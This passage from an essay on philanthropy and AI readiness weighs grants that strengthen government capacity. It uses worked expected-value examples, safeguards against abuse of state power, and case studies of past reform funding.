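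This reply shows that a weak state isn't necessarily safe, but not that every reform is. Someone who seizes a weak state gets little control over the country, and the state's weakness may later help a rival replace him. Someone who captures a state with records of where everybody lives and works is much harder to remove, and could become harder still if AI did the work of the police. Entrenchment is therefore a greater worry in strong states. South Africa's experience is a stronger argument for reforms that obstruct a corrupt leader, like those in the lower half of the table, than for giving ministers better data.

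### Safeguards a grant can require

The risk that a government will abuse its new capacity can decide whether a grant passes the test for funding it mainly for AI reasons. Hypothetical grant C was worth 120 units in total, compared with 100 for the best AI-specific grant. Suppose the donor left this risk out of the 120, and there is a 10 percent chance that an abusive government inherits the new capacity and uses it to do 250 units of extra harm. That takes an expected 25 units off readiness, so the total falls to 95 and the grant fails. If safeguards halve the harm, the total is 107.5 and the grant passes, as long as the safeguards reduce the grant's other benefits by less than 7.5 units.

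A donor can write rules into a grant agreement, but the next government doesn't have to follow them. The best safeguards are therefore built into the project itself, so that an abusive leader would need time and other people's help to remove them.

- **Leave out sensitive data.** The system should not record religion, ethnicity or political activity unless a service truly needs it, and should delete other data on a fixed schedule.
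- **Keep databases separate.** Agencies can answer a narrow question, such as whether a person earned wages last month, without sharing the whole file. The expiry dates and outside logs that suit a digital service unit belong here too.
- **Let software say yes and people say no.** A named official should approve any decision to stop a payment, open an investigation or restrict someone's movement. The person affected should be able to appeal before the decision takes effect, except in a narrow class of urgent cases.
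- **Control changes to AI systems.** At least two people from different bodies should approve new instructions for any AI that makes decisions about citizens, and auditors should be able to read every earlier version.
- **Protect refusal.** The project should not remove an official's right to outside review after refusing an order she believes is unlawful.
- **Fund the checks as well.** If a $10 million project strengthens a ministry, the donor could reserve $2 million for the auditors, legislative staff or watchdogs who will scrutinise it.
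- **Pay in stages.** The donor should stop paying if the government dismisses the project's independent overseers or asks for one of the safeguards to be removed. This cannot take back what the government already has, so the most dangerous components should come last or not at all.

Before the first payment, the donor can test the design with an exercise. A small team plays a new minister who wants to punish 1,000 critics and has full legal control of the agency but no respect for the law. The team works out what the minister could do in the first 24 hours, how many officials would have to help, and who outside the government would know. If two engineers could produce the critics' addresses by the evening without anyone else finding out, the donor should have the system redesigned or refuse the grant.

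## Weigh philanthropy's record of making government work better

Private donors have helped to change how governments work, but mostly when officials already wanted the change or events were pushing them towards it. In the best study of such help, American cities kept using only about a quarter of the ideas they had tested. This record matters because how much a grant helps government prepare for transformative AI depends first on the chance that it causes a reform that would not otherwise have happened.

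### What donors have bought

Donors can pay for research and blueprints, advocacy, technical help, people placed in government, or a "field" of organisations working on the same problem.

The New York Bureau of Municipal Research, which took that name in 1907, is an early American example of donors funding research into city government. Andrew Carnegie, John D. Rockefeller and other rich New Yorkers paid for it. Its investigators compared what the city had bought with what contractors had delivered. Their evidence about Manhattan's streets helped persuade the governor to remove the borough president, John Ahearn, though the bureau can't take all the credit, because the city's own investigators had confirmed the findings. The aldermen promptly re-elected Ahearn, and the courts didn't remove him until 1909. The bureau had a more lasting effect on budgets. It helped the city show what each sum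 in its budget was for, and reformers elsewhere set up bureaus of their own.

In 1916 the businessman Robert Brookings and other donors founded the Institute for Government Research in Washington. Its director, William Willoughby, helped draft the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921, which gave presidents a budget office and created the GAO, the auditor that later examined DOGE. Willoughby's work on the act may be philanthropy's most valuable contribution to American administration. But Congress would probably have passed a similar law without the institute's help, though perhaps later or in a worse form. President Taft had already asked for a national budget in 1912, and the First World War had multiplied the federal debt about twentyfold.

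Advocacy has a patchier record. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, led two private commissions on the public service. The first, in 1989, recommended raising senior officials' pay and cutting the number of political appointees from about 3,000 to 2,000. Congress raised senior pay that year, but an official commission had already proposed a larger rise. The cut in appointees never happened. The second, in 2003, proposed regrouping the government into a few large departments, but Congress did not take up the plan.

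The effects of technical help are easier to trace. In 2018 San Francisco's chief prosecutor promised to clear old marijuana convictions, and his staff began reviewing the files by hand. Code for America, a nonprofit that Jennifer Pahlka founded in 2009, then wrote software that found 8,132 eligible convictions. A new state law already required prosecutors to review such cases by July 2020, so the software mainly saved time. In 2022 donors committed $100 million to Code for America for a far harder project, improving access to benefits in 15 states.

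Code for America's *2025 Impact Report* describes work that resembles surge capacity. After the January 2025 wildfires in Los Angeles County, a team mapped in less than a month what survivors had to do, from finding temporary housing to getting permits to rebuild. Mapping these steps doesn't by itself rehouse anyone, so a donor should ask how many of the delays on the map the county then removed.

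From about 2011, the Pew-MacArthur Results First Initiative helped states compare the costs and benefits of public programmes, using a model from Washington State. New Mexico's legislature included the comparisons in its budget reports. But New Mexico had passed a law on performance budgeting in 1999, so it was already inclined to use them. Pew and MacArthur have since ended the initiative.

Fellowships place people in government for a year or two. TechCongress has sent technologists to congressional offices since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed AI and biosecurity specialists in Congress and federal agencies since 2022, starting with about $3 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Both can count their fellows and how many stay in public service, but some of them would have taken government jobs anyway. An office that gets a free specialist may also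 put off hiring one. *Government Reform Needs a Field* (Healy, 2026) warns that placing people without changing the system around them tends to end in failure or heroic workarounds.

### Why cities dropped ideas they had tested

In 2015 Bloomberg Philanthropies committed $42 million to What Works Cities, which helps mid-sized American cities use data and evidence. The Behavioural Insights Team, which began inside the British government, opened a North American office that year, partly to support the programme. Its staff helped cities write letters, emails and texts to persuade more people to do things such as pay a bill or apply to join the police, and tested the messages in randomised trials.

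In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 of these trials, which 67 departments in 30 cities had run between 2015 and 2019. Starting in March 2021, they spent a year asking each department what it had sent out since its trial, and got an answer for all 73. They counted an idea as adopted if the department had used at least one of the tested versions again.

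The departments adopted only 20 of the 73 changes, or 27 percent, even though conditions were about as favourable as a donor could hope for. The changes were inexpensive, city staff had helped to design them, and the cities had dealt with legal and political objections beforehand.

| What differed between trials | Adoption rate | Adoption rate in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | Clear positive effect: 30% | Zero or negative effect: 25% |
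| Size of city | Larger: 32% | Smaller: 22% |
| What Works Cities certification | Certified: 30% | Not certified: 24% |
| The city employee who worked on the trial | Still there: 33% | Gone: 19% |
| Type of message | Changed an existing one: 67% | Created a new one: 12% |

Only the last difference, 55 percentage points, was statistically significant. The researchers and practitioners who forecast the results had expected it to be 11.

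DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inertia. A department that already sends a letter has the staff and routine to keep sending it, so it only needs to change the wording. If the message is new, somebody has to set up the whole process again after the trial. The gap was similar for online messages, so printing costs don't explain it. It also appeared within the same city, which rules out differences between well-run and badly run cities. When asked what would help most, city staff ranked priority from their leaders above money, extra staff or training, and put stronger evidence and reminders last.

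If the cities had adopted every effective message, the outcomes they cared about would have improved by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The actual improvement was about 0.9 points.

The study is too small to show that a city's capacity makes no difference, and population and a certificate are crude measures of capacity. Rewording a letter is also very different from rewriting a promotion system. But a reform that needs new laws, money and union agreement faces more obstacles, so 27 percent is probably too high a starting estimate for such a reform.

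A donor can use the result to choose between designs. For example, sending AI companies' urgent warnings to the security centre that Services Australia already runs would change an existing routine, whereas a new hotline would need its own staff and budget and would be easier to abandon.

### The Recoding America Fund

The Recoding America Fund launched in October 2025, planning to raise and spend $120 million over six years. Its early backers included Arnold Ventures, Alta Futures and the Packard Foundation, but it still had a lot of fundraising to do, according to FedScoop's *In the age of DOGE, new venture aims war chest at government*. The Packard Foundation's *Digital Harbor Foundation Inc* lists grants of $150,000 to plan the fund and $500,000 to the fund itself. The $120 million is best treated as a target until the fund says how much it has raised.

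The fund's founders think an outdated way of running government is a common cause of failures in housing, schools and defence. Their remedies are largely those in Pahlka and Greenway's reform plan. In The States Forum's *Making Government Work for the People*, Pahlka says leaders usually push a favourite project past the obstacles and leave the other 90 percent of government as it was. She wants them to remove the obstacles for everyone. Anne Healy, the fund's chief executive, described one such obstacle to Harvard Kennedy School. Federal reviewers took nearly a year to consider a single checkbox that would let veterans enrol in health care on their disability form.

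The fund's grants so far include:

- money for the Foundation for American Innovation to bring together conservatives who want a limited but capable government;
- money for the Roosevelt Institute to do similar work with progressives and public-sector unions;
- support for the Institute for Progress to record lessons from the CHIPS Act, which subsidised American semiconductor factories;
- support for the Niskanen Center and the National Academy of Public Administration to compare 40 states' civil-service systems.

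It has also joined the Center for Civic Futures, a nonprofit, in a $10 million round of grants for state benefit systems. StateScoop's *Can AI reshape how states manage vendors?* reports that prototypes could receive up to $500,000 and real-world tests up to $2 million. Awards are due in September 2026. The center's first round drew more than 400 applications for seven grants. Maryland won two of the seven, together worth $2.6 million, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Maryland secures $2.6M in national AI grants for public services* (2026).

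These projects could help a state through a surge in claims, but a donor should check what each project does rather than rely on its name. The center also runs a $500,000 "AI Readiness Project", which StateScoop describes as an effort to speed up the use of AI in state governments. Wider use of AI would not by itself give a state a plan for an AI emergency.

The early results are mostly activities. In July 2026 Healy listed grants and new alliances, and reported that donors and partners had begun to use Pahlka's ideas unprompted. Those results are reasonable after nine months, but they aren't evidence of faster services. North Carolina's proposed new civil-service system may provide an earlier test. Michael Leahy, a former chief information officer of Maryland, told FedScoop that he wanted to hear more about which problems the fund would tackle and how.

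Healy acknowledges several difficulties. The people who work on state capacity are mostly technocrats and centrists, but lasting reform needs credible supporters in every faction. Researchers know much more about the problems than about which solutions work. Reforms spread among Republican states or among Democratic states, but seldom from one group to the other. Organised groups defend the present rules almost unopposed, so the fund also lobbies through a separate legal arm. The field also has nothing like the Federalist Society, which spent decades training conservative lawyers and placing them in influential jobs.

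The last problem is hard to solve within a six-year fund, and harder if AI timelines are short. If the fund starts training reformers in 2027, many of them will reach senior jobs only after it has closed. Healy also calls money the binding constraint, but the city staff in the adoption study put their leaders' priorities ahead of money. This suggests that the fund's political work may be worth more than another set of blueprints.

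### Where the "three cents" come from

Healy writes that only three cents of every dollar philanthropy has spent on democracy went to improving the capacity of government. Applicants may use this figure to argue that the work is neglected. It comes from Daniel Stid, a longtime democracy funder who sits on the Recoding America Fund's advisory council. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, he cites an early 2022 survey of Candid's database of foundation grants. The survey found $14.7 billion in grants for democracy over the previous decade, of which $478 million, or 3.3 percent, went to government capacity and performance.

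Stid doesn't say which grants he counted as capacity and performance, and that choice greatly affects the result. *America's foundations can grant democracy room to breathe* (Smith, 2021), by Candid's then president, put grants for "government rules and performance" at $2.3 billion out of nearly $10 billion since 2011, or about 23 percent. *Philanthropy and U.S. democracy since the 2016 election* (Dayal, 2020) gave an average of 31 percent for the whole "government" category, using a database that can count one grant under several headings. Stid's definition must be much narrower than either.

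The total is just as uncertain. Dayal counted $1.8 billion in democracy grants for 2018. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that a newer database lists $9.7 billion for 2022, nearly twice its total for 2018. Its 2018 total must therefore be around $5 billion, almost three times Dayal's.

Foundations may well spend little on how government works, but "three cents" is too precise. Some relevant grants, such as those for better benefit applications, may also be classified under health or poverty instead of democracy. The area may already be less neglected, too. Stid counted about $48 million a year in foundation grants, and the Recoding America Fund alone would add $20 million a year if it reached its target. Nobody can check the new share yet because, according to Fortune's *We will not be intimidated into silence* (2026), full data on recent grants will not be public for several years.

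### The Abundance and Growth Fund

Coefficient Giving's Abundance and Growth Fund also began in 2025 with $120 million, but it is a separate fund with a different purpose. State capacity is one of its seven main grant areas, which also include housing, energy and clinical trials. Open Philanthropy's *Announcing the new leader of our Abundance and Growth Fund* describes the aims of the state capacity work as helping government hire and keep good staff and removing procedures that slow it down.

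Coefficient Giving's Abundance and Growth Fund requires applicants to show that their work could raise economic growth and lower the cost of living in rich countries, and it aims for a minimum level of cost-effectiveness (*Apply for a Grant from the Abundance and Growth Fund*). None of these criteria concerns AI emergencies, so the fund's support for a civil-service reform is evidence for the bonus claim but not for the readiness claim, even though Watney's team at the same organisation takes AI as its starting point.

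The fund also affects what another donor's money achieves. If the fund would pay for a reform for reasons unrelated to AI, a donor who pays for it first because of AI only frees the fund to spend its money on something else, such as housing policy. The donor should ask the applicant who else has seen the proposal and what they decided.

### How much of a reform a donor can claim

When several donors back the same reform, each can be tempted to claim all the credit. Suppose a reform is worth 100 units and has no chance without outside money. Either of two donors alone would give it a 30 percent chance, and both together would give it 50 percent. If each claims the full expected value of 50 units, their claims total 100, twice what they achieved together.

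When deciding whether to give, a donor who knows that the other has already committed should count only the 20 units that joining would add. A fair way to divide the credit afterwards is the Shapley value, which averages the 30 units a donor adds by joining first and the 20 it adds by joining second. Each donor then gets credit for 25 units, and the shares add up to 50.

Many grants speed up a reform that would have happened anyway, as Code for America's software did in San Francisco. If a reform yields 10 units of benefit a year and the grant brings it forward by two years, the grant contributes 20 units, however long the reform lasts. The grant helps with AI readiness only if an emergency comes during those two years.

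To estimate these numbers, the donor can write down before the grant what would probably happen without it, and by when. Afterwards, an independent evaluator can interview officials who supported the reform and officials who opposed it, and check whether drafts that the grantee paid for appear in the final rules. A competitive round allows a better estimate, because the funder can follow the agencies that narrowly missed a grant and see how many went ahead with their projects anyway. The Center for Civic Futures could do this, since it turned down more than 390 applications.

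Published accounts will usually make a donor too optimistic. Grantees write reports with the next grant in mind, and organisations that have closed rarely write any. Suppose 10 of 100 grants succeed, and people publish accounts of 8 of the successes and 9 of the 90 failures. A donor who reads all 17 accounts will see a success rate of 47 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent.

The adoption study largely avoids this bias because the Behavioural Insights Team shared its records of failed trials as well as successful ones. But the team also abandoned 27 trials before finishing them. If the cities adopted none of the ideas in those trials, the adoption rate falls from 27 percent to about 20 percent.

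### Whether private money should shape public administration

Tax breaks for philanthropy let powerful people impose their will on everyone else, according to an article in The Fulcrum. Voters can't remove a donor, and other taxpayers help pay for the tax breaks.

The worry that funders will influence the work they support dates back to the New York bureau. One of its founders, William Allen, resigned in 1914 and accused Rockefeller's side of making its money conditional on changes to the bureau's work, including its criticism of the city's schools. Rockefeller's side denied it. In 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows supported by Open Philanthropy's money were working on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would favour the concerns of their funder and of leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in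 Anthropic. The fellows may have given honest advice, but an office without its own experts can't easily tell whether they did.

Private interests would still influence government administration if donors stayed out. Robert Gordon, who leads the Recoding America Fund's work with states, told StateScoop that states depend on their technology suppliers even to learn how much a service should cost. Stid argues in Stanford Social Innovation Review that politicians neglect the institutions they run, partly because attacking bureaucracy wins votes. He thinks donors should build capacity that any elected government can use, and keep funding it whichever party wins.

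Pahlka similarly says that the fund works on how government acts and leaves elected leaders to decide what it does. This is a good defence of funding better software and shorter forms, but a weaker one for changes to personnel rules, because making officials easier to dismiss also changes who can resist a minister. Private money for such changes needs more scrutiny, especially when it pays for lobbying.

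Some conditions would answer much of the objection. The donor should be as open about every grant as about staff lent to an agency, and should have no right to withhold findings. A donor with money in AI companies should not pay for the people who regulate or test those companies. The project should have a date by which the government either takes over the cost or lets the work end, so that elected officials decide whether it continues.

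## Put the estimates together: three grant proposals worked through

The donor can now combine delay, abuse and the chance of causing a reform in one formula, and use it to compare three ways of spending $10 million. With the illustrative numbers below, an expert reserve is best if AI emergencies come early, and oversight of the government's own AI is best if they come late and the risk of abuse is high. A state civil-service overhaul never qualifies as AI preparation, though it may still be worth funding for other reasons.

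### The formula

**Value of a grant = O + A − H**

O is the expected ordinary benefit to the public, A is the expected AI benefit, and H is the expected harm from abuse. Each is a product:

- O = c × b
- A = c × t × s × D
- H = c × p × h

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | Chance that the grant causes a reform that would not otherwise have happened |
| b | Ordinary benefit if the reform happens |
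| t | Chance that the reform is in force when an AI emergency comes, and still owes this to the grant |
| s | Share of the government's response that depends on the reform |
| D | Loss that a complete response would avert |
| p | Chance that an abusive government inherits the reform |
| h | Extra harm that this government could then do |

As before, the best AI-specific use of the money is worth 100 units. AI readiness, after subtracting any added danger, is A − H.

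Because c appears in all three products, a donor who doubts that the grant will cause the reform should discount the ordinary benefits by the same proportion as the AI benefits. Applicants sometimes discount only the AI benefits, which makes the ordinary benefits of a doubtful project look safe.

For b, the donor can use Coefficient Giving's method for comparing gains to people with different incomes, which Hickman (2025) explains in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*. The method values extra income at $50,000 × ln(new income ÷ old income), where ln is the natural logarithm. An extra $500 is worth about $500 to someone who earns $50,000, but about $2,400 to someone who earns $10,000. A reform that gets benefits to poor claimants can therefore have a large ordinary value even if the sums are small.

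### Where multiplication misleads

The formula multiplies averages, which gives the wrong answer when the inputs are correlated. Suppose half of all states are eager to reform, with c at 0.25 and t at 0.5, and the other half are reluctant, with c at 0.05 and t at 0.1. Multiplying the averages gives 0.15 × 0.3, or 0.045. The true average is 0.065, and a donor who can tell which states are eager and funds only those gets 0.125.

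The formula also assumes that improving part of a response averts a proportional part of the loss. This is roughly true of benefit payments, where each claim paid helps someone, but not of responses in which every part has to work. Warning and execution, for example, may each be useless without the other, and some of the loss-of-control scenarios that Mengesha and colleagues rated have the same problem. If a government lacks three essential capabilities and a grant supplies one, s is close to zero.

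Small errors also multiply, so changing one input at a time can make a grant look much safer than it is. Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) describes a grant to develop a cheap test for lead in paint, with an estimated return of about 6,500 times its cost. The funder requires about 2,000, and the grant still passes if any one input is at the pessimistic end of its range. But if five inputs are at the pessimistic end, the estimate falls to less than 700.

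### The three proposals

**A state civil-service overhaul.** The grant would help a state with a tenth of the country's people replace its rules for hiring, promoting and dismissing civil servants. It pays for draft laws, pilots and political work.

**An expert reserve.** A nonprofit recruits several hundred AI experts, checks them for conflicts of interest and trains them with the agencies that might need them. The government pays the experts when it calls them up.

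**Oversight of government AI.** The grant pays for training, audit methods and specialists on loan, so that legislative staff and auditors can examine how federal agencies use AI. The legislature would have to fund permanent posts.

The inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured most of them, and a donor should replace them with local figures.

| Input | Overhaul | Reserve | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
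| c | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| b | 400 | 20 | 60 |
| t, early AI | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| t, late AI | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| s | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| D | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| p, low or high | 0.05 or 0.25 | 0.05 or 0.25 | 0.05 or 0.25 |
| h | 400 | 100 | −1,000 |

**Chance of causing the reform (c).** The overhaul gets 0.15 because American cities kept about a quarter of the small changes they had tested, and a new personnel law is much harder to achieve. Coefficient Giving's *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* also notes that many of the claimed successes of such funding were diffuse and sometimes took more than ten years. The reserve gets 0.30 because a donor can build most of it without a new law, but no more than that because others are already working on the idea. According to ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, a presidential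 memorandum already provides for surge capacity.

Oversight gets 0.25 because auditors can cover AI in the audits they already do. In March, for example, the GAO reported that a research group at the IRS had lost 63 people who worked on AI, while the agency had 126 uses of AI and planned more. The IRS agreed to write a workforce plan, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*, but agreeing to write a plan is much easier than hiring people.

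**Ordinary benefit (b).** The overhaul gets by far the highest estimate because it would affect every service the state runs. Auditors would find some ordinary waste and error. The reserve would do little between emergencies.

**Being in force when needed (t).** The median arrival date is 2028 for early AI and 2050 for late AI. The lag table gives the chance that each reform starts in time, assuming the overhaul takes six years and the others take two. The donor then lowers that chance because a reform may be abandoned, or may have happened by then anyway. Early AI leaves little time for either, so the donor multiplies the chance by 0.9 for all three reforms. For the overhaul, 0.14 × 0.9 is about 0.13.

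If AI arrives late, the best evidence on how long reforms last comes from referendums. Groff's *How long do policy changes matter* tracked more than 800 policies that narrowly passed or narrowly failed in American states after 1900. A century later, just under 80 percent of those that passed were in place, but so were just under 40 percent of those that failed, because many passed at a later attempt. The gap was also more than 40 percentage points after 20 years. The overhaul therefore keeps 40 percent of its chance, which gives 0.79 × 0.4, or 0.32. Oversight keeps the same share, which is generous unless the legislature makes the new posts permanent.

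Other assumptions would give a much lower figure. Hickman says Coefficient Giving assumes by default that a grant brings a benefit forward by five years. An overhaul that starts in 2033 would then help only if the emergency came by 2038, and the lag formula gives that a 12 percent chance if the median date is 2050. Groff thinks such assumptions are too short by more than a factor of ten. The referendum data are better evidence than a default, but they show only whether a policy remained in place, not how well officials carried it out. Groff also warns that transformative AI could make an old policy irrelevant while it is still in force.

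If AI arrives late, the reserve keeps only 20 percent of its chance because its money will have run out. CBO's *S. 1324, Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act* (2021), a cost estimate by Congress's budget office, covers a similar reserve at CISA. Ten managers would cost $10 million over about five years, and each reservist on duty would cost about $440,000 a year, half of it for equipment and software. The donor could therefore fund the managers for about five years, but the whole scheme, at $17 million a year, for only seven months.

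**Share of the response (s).** The overhaul gets 0.20 because simpler rules and better software help more than hiring when claims surge. Outside experts can find the flaw in a power grid's AI, but the grid's staff have to keep the electricity on. Similarly, the agency has to repair any faulty system that auditors find.

**Loss averted (D).** These are the weakest figures. They assume that a complete national response would avert 10,000 units of loss, a hundred times the value of the best AI-specific grant. Of that loss, a tenth would fall in the state with the overhaul, half would come from emergencies in which outside AI experts would matter, and a fifth would come from failures of the government's own AI. These categories overlap.

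**Abuse (p and h).** A new administration could use faster hiring and dismissal to fill a state government with loyalists, so the overhaul gets an h of 400. The reserve gets 100 because it is small and temporary. A bill for the CISA reserve would have allowed 30 reservists at a time for up to six months each, required notice to Congress whenever the agency called one up, and ended the scheme after four years (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Department of Homeland Security Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act*, 2023).

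Oversight has a negative h because auditors and legislative staff are hard to misuse and make other abuses harder. The need for oversight may also be growing. An Agriculture Department official has said that staff cuts make it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If fewer officials check what AI does, auditors will have more errors and abuses to find. But the figure of −1,000 is a guess, and an abusive government can refuse to answer auditors' questions.

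### The arithmetic

| | O | A, early AI | A, late AI | H, low risk | H, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 0.15 × 400 = 60 | 0.15 × 0.13 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 3.9 | 0.15 × 0.32 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 9.6 | 0.15 × 0.05 × 400 = 3 | 0.15 × 0.25 × 400 = 15 |
| Reserve | 0.30 × 20 = 6 | 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.25 × 5,000 = 112.5 | 0.30 × 0.18 × 0.25 × 5,000 = 67.5 | 0.30 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.5 | 0.30 × 0.25 × 100 = 7.5 |
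| Oversight | 0.25 × 60 = 15 | 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 2,000 = 30 | 0.25 × 0.37 × 0.20 × 2,000 = 37 | 0.25 × 0.05 × −1,000 = −12.5 | 0.25 × 0.25 × −1,000 = −62.5 |

Adding O and A and subtracting H gives these totals, to the nearest whole number:

| | Early AI, low risk of abuse | Early AI, high risk | Late AI, low risk | Late AI, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 61 | 49 | 67 | 55 |
| Reserve | **117** | **111** | **72** | 66 |
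| Oversight | 58 | 108 | 65 | **115** |

The gap between 111 and 108 means nothing, given how rough the inputs are. Nor do the small differences between the three totals for late AI and low risk. In that case all three are worth less than 100, so the donor should fund something else, such as policy work on CAISI's budget. (The 100 stays fixed here for simplicity. A real donor should estimate the alternative again for each case, since its value also depends on when AI arrives.)

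### Which inputs change the ranking

The chance of abuse matters most. Oversight becomes a better choice than the reserve once the donor puts that chance above about 8 percent if AI arrives late, or 26 percent if it arrives early. If oversight prevented only half as much harm as assumed, these thresholds would rise to 14 and 47 percent. A donor choosing between the two should spend more time on who might govern and whether auditors could still do their work than on small differences in AI forecasts.

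ARI argues that a reserve chartered by Congress would last longer than one based on executive authority. Suppose a law with steady funding let the reserve keep 40 percent of its chance if AI arrives late, instead of 20 percent. Its t would rise to 0.37, and its total would be 143 if the risk of abuse is low and 137 if it is high. The reserve would rank first in all four cases. The donor might do better to spend part of the money on making the reserve permanent than on recruiting more experts.

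The overhaul ranks first only if its ordinary benefits, b, are larger than estimated. With late AI and a low risk of abuse, raising b from 400 to 440 lifts its total to just over 72, which puts it narrowly ahead. The benefits could easily be that large, but that would be a reason to fund the overhaul as a good-government project rather than as preparation for AI.

One Coefficient Giving grant suggests that estimates of time need more checking than estimates of success. More than a year after it funded a trial of a tuberculosis treatment, Coefficient Giving thought it should have put the chance of success at 30 percent instead of 40. Its estimates of time were much further off. It thought the grant had sped up adoption by about three years instead of one, and that widespread use might take 18 years, when it had allowed eight for the trials.

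### Which proposals pass the test for "mainly"

For the two-part test, the best AI-specific alternative is worth 100, or more if one of the other AI-specific proposals here is worth more.

| | Readiness supplies more than half | Beats the best AI-specific alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | Never | Never |
| Reserve | In all four cases | Only with early AI |
| Oversight | In all four cases | Only with late AI and a high risk of abuse |

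No change in timing would make the overhaul's AI benefit larger than its ordinary benefit. If the reform took effect immediately and lasted forever, t would be 1, and the AI benefit of success would be 0.20 × 1,000, or 200 units, compared with 400 units of ordinary benefit. A higher chance of causing the reform would not change the comparison, because it would raise both expected benefits in proportion. Nor would other states copying the law, because they would get the ordinary benefits as well.

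The applicant could pass the first part by redesigning the project. Suppose the grant covered only the office that pays unemployment claims, with c at 0.25, b at 100, s at 0.6 and a lag of two years. With late AI, t would be 0.37. The AI benefit would then be 0.25 × 0.37 × 0.6 × 1,000, or about 56, and the ordinary benefit would be 25. Readiness would supply most of the value, but the total of about 80 would still be below 100.

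### Signs of a mistaken decision

A funder who has already made the grant can look for the same problems in the file.

**A proposal may have changed only its description.** The funder should ask what the applicant added, dropped or moved when it began to call the project AI preparation. If nothing changed, the applicant needs to show that the old design already suited an AI emergency. An organisation can easily adopt a new label without changing its work. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that in 2026 the Department of War renamed its digital and AI office the Super Intelligence Office but left its existing programmes as they were. That office had worked on AI before the change, which many civil-service projects had not.

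**Nobody has named an emergency function.** A donor can ask, "Which office will do what, in the first week of an emergency, that it could not do today?" The think tank CNAS (2025) groups the capacities government needs under situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. Those headings are useful for organising a strategy, but a donor can't estimate s from a heading alone. The donor can test a specific answer, such as "The claims office will pay 100,000 people a week without extra staff."

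**The benefits come after the expected need.** The funder should ask in which month the office will first work differently, and when the applicant expects the emergency. Some applications quote a forecast for 2028 to show urgency, then describe a six-year plan. An early milestone helps to expose the mismatch. For hiring, Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, suggests testing whether the organisation could take on an interested candidate within two months. MeriTalk reports that about 11,000 technologists have told her group they are interested in public service, so a slow agency cannot simply blame a lack of candidates.

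**There is no plan for a change of government.** A donor can ask, "If the next leader dislikes this project, what can he or she end with one order, and who will keep the rest going?" The answer should cover staff and services as well as the organisation itself, because a unit can survive and still lose much of what it built, as the US Digital Service did. The renamed unit still recruits technologists for two-year terms, and its acting head says it has projects at a dozen agencies. But the government ended Direct File and had a net loss of about 16,700 technology staff, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026).
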